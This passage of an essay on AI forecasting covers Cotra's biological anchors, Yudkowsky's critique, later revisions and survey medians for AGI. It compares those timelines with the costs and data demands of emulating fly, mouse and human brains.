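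| Evolution | All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

Task length matters because a network may get feedback only after it finishes a task. If each attempt lasts an hour instead of a second, the same number of attempts takes 3,600 times as much computation.

The evolution anchor comes mostly from tiny worms. About 10²¹ nematodes may be alive at any time. If each one's nervous system does 10⁴ operations a second, and this has gone on for 10¹⁶ seconds, or around 300 million years, the total is

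10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹.

Repeating evolution's trial and error gives a rough upper limit on how hard human-level AI is to build, though it sounds absurd as a plan for building it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who could run that much trial and error would presumably produce it too.

Cotra weighted each anchor and left a 10% chance that all of them were too low. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

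### AI has passed the lifetime mark

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain that has been running for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, has done

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure. Carlsmith's highest value for the brain, 10¹⁷ operations a second, raises the lifetime figure to 10²⁶, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 passed even that in February 2025.

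GPT-4 was not a human-level AI. It succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. So a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough to produce human-level AI with the methods engineers had in 2023. This is unsurprising if human intelligence depends heavily on evolution, which the lifetime anchor leaves out.

Cotra hadn't expected 10²⁴ to be enough either. She put the typical requirement for this anchor at 10²⁸ because early human technology is often much less efficient than nature's equivalent. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

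Passing the mark does weaken the claim that human-level AI must wait for much more powerful computers. If Byrnes is right and somebody finds a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, companies already have enough computing power to use it. The date of human-level AI would then depend mainly on when someone made the discovery, and that timing is much harder to predict from a graph than the price of chips.

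### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's essay rejects all forecasts of this kind. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need given what they know. If C(t) is the computing power available in year t, K(t) is the state of knowledge and R is the requirement, AGI becomes possible when

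C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but he didn't know how knowledge of AI would grow or how the computing power required for AGI depended on that knowledge. Yudkowsky says biology shows only how much computation evolution needed for one very strange design.

He compares this to forecasting AGI from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. They also compute differently. Neurons work slowly and in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps in sequence each second, and some tasks need far fewer operations when done in sequence.

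The comparison with electricity is too strong, because computation is at least relevant. The Chinchilla study found that more training computation reliably lowers a language model's loss. But we can't infer from this relationship, or from anything about the brain, what loss would correspond to a human mind.

Cotra's model accounted for growing knowledge by halving the computation required every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky replied that new ideas do more than reduce the computation an old approach needs. He said Cotra's rate implied that a programmer with only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he thought was plainly false. He also argued that such forecasts will tend to overestimate the computation required, because people keep finding methods that need less.

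Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that biological anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. That is a reasonable defence of anchors such as evolution, but many readers treated the median as a forecast, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that use.

### Revisions and a retrospective

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. Her main reason was that AI might not need to do all of a scientist's work to transform the world, because if it could automate most AI research, better systems would soon follow. She also came to think it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

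Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at the forecast and argues that Cotra's approach worked well except for one badly wrong number. It draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. But she and Davidson assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI found a factor of about 3. Together with longer training runs, this meant that effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, the difference is

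3.6⁵ ≈ 600 against 10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000.

At the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, reaching 140,000 would have taken more than nine years.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. In later research, however, efficiency improved fastest on the hardest tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

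With Epoch AI's numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander also reports that the choice of anchors hardly matters. Using only the anchor based on a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days gives nearly the same date as averaging all the anchors, because the very high and very low ones cancel out.

But the anchors may still have been too high. If algorithms improved threefold each year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 240 times as many operations, or roughly 10²⁹. That is above the lifetime anchor but only about one-eightieth of the anchor for short tasks. Yet by 2025 the best models could complete some software tasks that take people hours. This fits Cotra's later view that long tasks may not require equally long training tasks, and Yudkowsky's warning that such estimates would be too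 high.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky expected that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find a new approach before 2050, and Alexander thinks the first is happening so far. No completely new approach has replaced deep learning since 2020, and effective computation has remained a useful measure. That is good evidence for Cotra's method, but it comes from a period when most leading systems were transformers. Yudkowsky's Go example compares methods from before and after a major change, and a steady rate of improvement is least likely to hold across such a change.

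Yudkowsky was also right that progress in knowledge was the hard part to predict, since the forecast was most wrong there. Correcting the number afterwards makes the model look better, but it doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the right number in 2020. Alexander's other evidence for the corrected date is that 2030 "matches the current vibes", which means it agrees with today's opinions but not yet with anything that has happened.

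## When human-level AI and brain emulation are expected

Forecasts for AGI from the past two years range from 2027 to the end of the century, depending on who is asked and what exactly they are forecasting. Opinion is therefore much less settled than Crox's single date of 2030 might suggest.

The best-known predicted dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest results. Metaculus collects predictions from volunteers.

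The fourth group is a small team known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The team forecasts narrower milestones than AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a date for an "automated coder", and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a "superhuman AI researcher".

| Who answered | When | What would have to exist | Condition | Median |
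|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | April–May 2026 | A system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
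| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a Turing test, a common-sense test and a mathematics exam, and masters *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | "General" AI: one system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
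| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | None stated | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

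### Why the dates are so far apart

A stricter definition should give a later date. Metaculus's two questions fit this pattern, but the two large surveys don't. AI Impacts included physical work in its definition and got 2042, while the Forecasting Research Institute left it out and got 2050.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the definition. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the difference. It is seven times as large as the gap between 2042 and 2050, which is therefore too small to support strong conclusions.

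Conditions also move the dates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The panel's conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions. The panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company builds it.

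The forecasts also come from different groups of people. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, is a handful of people who have spent years thinking about very fast progress.

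Forecasters disagree most deeply about whether recent trends will continue. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder would need. Someone who expects those trends to continue will almost inevitably predict an early date.

Many experts seem to expect a slowdown. The median expert on the institute's panel predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with that reliability. The length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every four and a half months since GPT-4. If the length at 80% reliability grew at the same rate, it would pass eight hours in a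 little over six months.

### The revisions of November 2026

As recently as January 2026, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could outperform top experts at nearly all intellectual work was 2035. He had pushed it back from 2031 over the previous nine months. In November he and his colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. The median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century.

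The main reason for the revision was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the doubling on a multiplicative scale, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of

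2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The worry is that faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research further.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR plotted test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

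In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that this is strong evidence about other work. AI research is done on computers, and many of its experiments give results quickly. Automating other professions may require data that developers can collect only slowly, however good their AI researchers are. Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

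Another objection is that AI can complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam finds this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

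Even some people who expect very rapid progress think the revision went too far. TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The evidence for 2027 is therefore much better for AI research than for white-collar work in general. METR's report is a good reason to expect faster progress in software and AI experiments, but it contains little about whether AI could replace an auditor. Naam's data suggest that even research inside AI companies is messier than the benchmark tasks.

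### Does anyone's date depend on neuroscience?

None of the dates in the table depends on brain-inspired methods. The surveys and Metaculus ask when AI will reach a certain ability, however it is built. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on the growth of present systems. Some respondents may expect a discovery in neuroscience, but the published medians don't show how many do.

In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Yet 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have said this while also thinking that AGI would require a breakthrough. The poll didn't establish whether the breakthrough would come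 from neuroscience, mathematics or somewhere else.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a slower path to AGI because current systems lack some necessary abilities. In October 2025 he said that AGI was about a decade away, partly because language models can't keep learning as people do. By December he was much more impressed by AI coding tools and wrote that programming was being "dramatically refactored", Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. The two statements are compatible, since an excellent programming tool could still be unable to learn a new job.

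The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In November 2025 he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and probably not this decade. He cited Kokotajlo's later dates as support, but a year afterwards Kokotajlo returned to 2027 for the intelligence explosion. Marcus may still be right, but he can no longer cite Kokotajlo in support. He usually proposes to address the weaknesses of language models by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, an approach that owes at least as much to older AI as to neuroscience.

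In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gets the earlier dates mainly by extrapolating the trend in AI time horizons. One of his reasons for later dates is that AI might need continuous learning that written notes can't replace. If neuroscience solved that problem, it could bring his later dates forward, but his earlier dates don't rely on neuroscience.

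Alexander also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of these jobs less than ten years after AGI exists. Disagreements about "when AGI comes" are sometimes really about this delay between AGI and its use in jobs.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Optimistic predictions of human-level AI have repeatedly been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010.

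Recently, forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The institute's newer panel has had a similar problem. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview nearly reached that in May. The digest of an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, likewise suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks.

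AI Impacts' respondents have also moved their date forward in every round:

| Year of survey | Median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

If forecasters used all the available evidence, their revisions should be hard to predict. Four surveys have moved in the same direction, so the next one might too, but they don't show how far. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular.

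These misses mostly concern benchmarks, and a forecaster could underestimate benchmark scores but still be right about jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but none of the forecasts is especially reliable. Both conclusions seem to apply to the table above as well.

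### Emulating a fly, a mouse and a person

Forecasts for emulation come from far fewer people. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons is plausible within the decade and would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expected emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly between 2029 and 2034. It described a human emulation as "a few decades away".

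These estimates aren't independent. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote the 2025 report, and the institute's article is about that report. Another co-author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, which would benefit from optimism about emulation. The dates also depend on somebody paying for the work and on researchers being able to collect the recordings and chemical data that fly models lack.

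Cost is a good way to see why a human brain is so much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100. At $100 per neuron, the wiring diagrams alone would cost:

| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion |
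| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |

To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron from $100, the figure for a zebrafish larva, to about 12 cents, a reduction by a factor of more than 800. The cost has fallen by a factor of 165 since the original worm connectome of 1986. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a zebrafish larva's, so $100 is probably too low a starting point.

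The images present a similar problem. If each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, is 10 nanometres wide and takes one byte, a cubic millimetre of brain contains

(10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵ voxels,

or a petabyte of images. A mouse brain has a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, which gives a little under half an exabyte (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). A human brain is 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres and so needs more than a zettabyte, or 1,000 exabytes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online companion to their report, give nearly the same figures, about 0.5 exabytes for the mouse and 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a person.

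Fast electron microscopes record 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At 150 million, one microscope would take about 90 years to image a mouse brain, and twenty would take under five. A human brain would take one microscope about 250,000 years, or a thousand microscopes about 250 years.

The tracing then needs checking. Experts who corrected neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work, so software will have to do nearly all of it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods have already reduced errors about tenfold.

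Researchers have two promising ways to reduce these costs. One is expansion microscopy, in which they swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish synapses. This also lets them label particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. The other is to give each neuron its own molecular "barcode", so that a computer can match separated pieces of the same cell without tracing the fibre between them.

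Running the finished model looks less difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a human, they estimate 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 100 times Carlsmith's highest estimate. An Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the human model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Some AI companies already have more than that. Moving data between the processors fast enough would be harder than doing the arithmetic.

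None of this would supply the missing knowledge of how neurons behave. Mapping is advancing faster than recording, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual cells in large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Modellers would have to infer what most neurons do from structure and chemistry. Learning is especially hard to measure because it requires following the same synapse over hours or days, and the methods that image every synapse destroy the tissue. The first human emulation might therefore behave plausibly for a short time but be unable to form new memories.

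Schons has suggested that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might follow in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. For a mouse, $1 billion is about $14 per neuron, which would have to cover mapping, recordings and modelling. His dates are therefore possible only if mapping becomes much cheaper soon.

### Markram's ten years

The most famous forecast of human brain simulation failed. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which had been building detailed simulations of rat cortex since 2005.

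In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised the project's narrow focus and management in an open letter and threatened a boycott. After a mediator's review, the project replaced its leadership in 2015, and Markram lost control of it. It then focused more on brain atlases, computing tools and shared databases.

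Also in 2015, Markram's team published its best-known simulation, which contained about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left useful atlases and software but no working model of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

Other groups have simulated networks of very simple neurons that approach the human brain in size. Markram's forecast failed mainly because nobody had a human wiring diagram or knew enough about the cells to fill in the rest. The same data are still missing, so today's forecasts of a "few decades" also deserve some suspicion. But current forecasters have a better plan, which is to test the method on a worm, a fish and a fly before attempting a mammal.

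### Which is likely to come first

Human-level AI will probably arrive before a human brain emulation. On the faster forecasts it arrives much earlier, since Metaculus's later date is 2032 and researchers don't yet have even a mouse connectome. The gap is smaller on the slower forecasts, and the expert panel's median, adjusted to about 2057, is later than Schons's date for a human emulation. But his date depends on billions of dollars that nobody has committed, whereas companies already spend hundreds of billions a year on AI.

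Progress on brain emulation also depends on how many people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide do so directly, and no more than about 5,000 if related fields count. AI companies can also sell a system that is far from human-level and use the income to build the next one. Half a human connectome would be scientifically valuable, but it wouldn't bring in enough money to fund the rest.

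AI is also likely to help emulation more than emulation helps AI. Neural networks already do most of the tracing, and better ones could remove much of the need for proofreading. Even with very capable AI, people or robots would still have to build microscopes and cut, stain and image tissue, and they would likely test the whole process on a mouse first. So human brain emulation would probably follow human-level AI by at least a year, and perhaps by much longer.

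Brain emulation could arrive before human-level AI if governments or companies stopped AI development for decades while neuroscience continued, or if AI stalled on a problem such as continual learning just as brain mapping became very cheap. Neither looks likely at present.

Whether a fly emulation will come before human-level AI is much less certain. An emulation between 2029 and 2034 would come well before the expert panel expects AGI, around the time Metaculus forecasts for its harder milestone, and after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.
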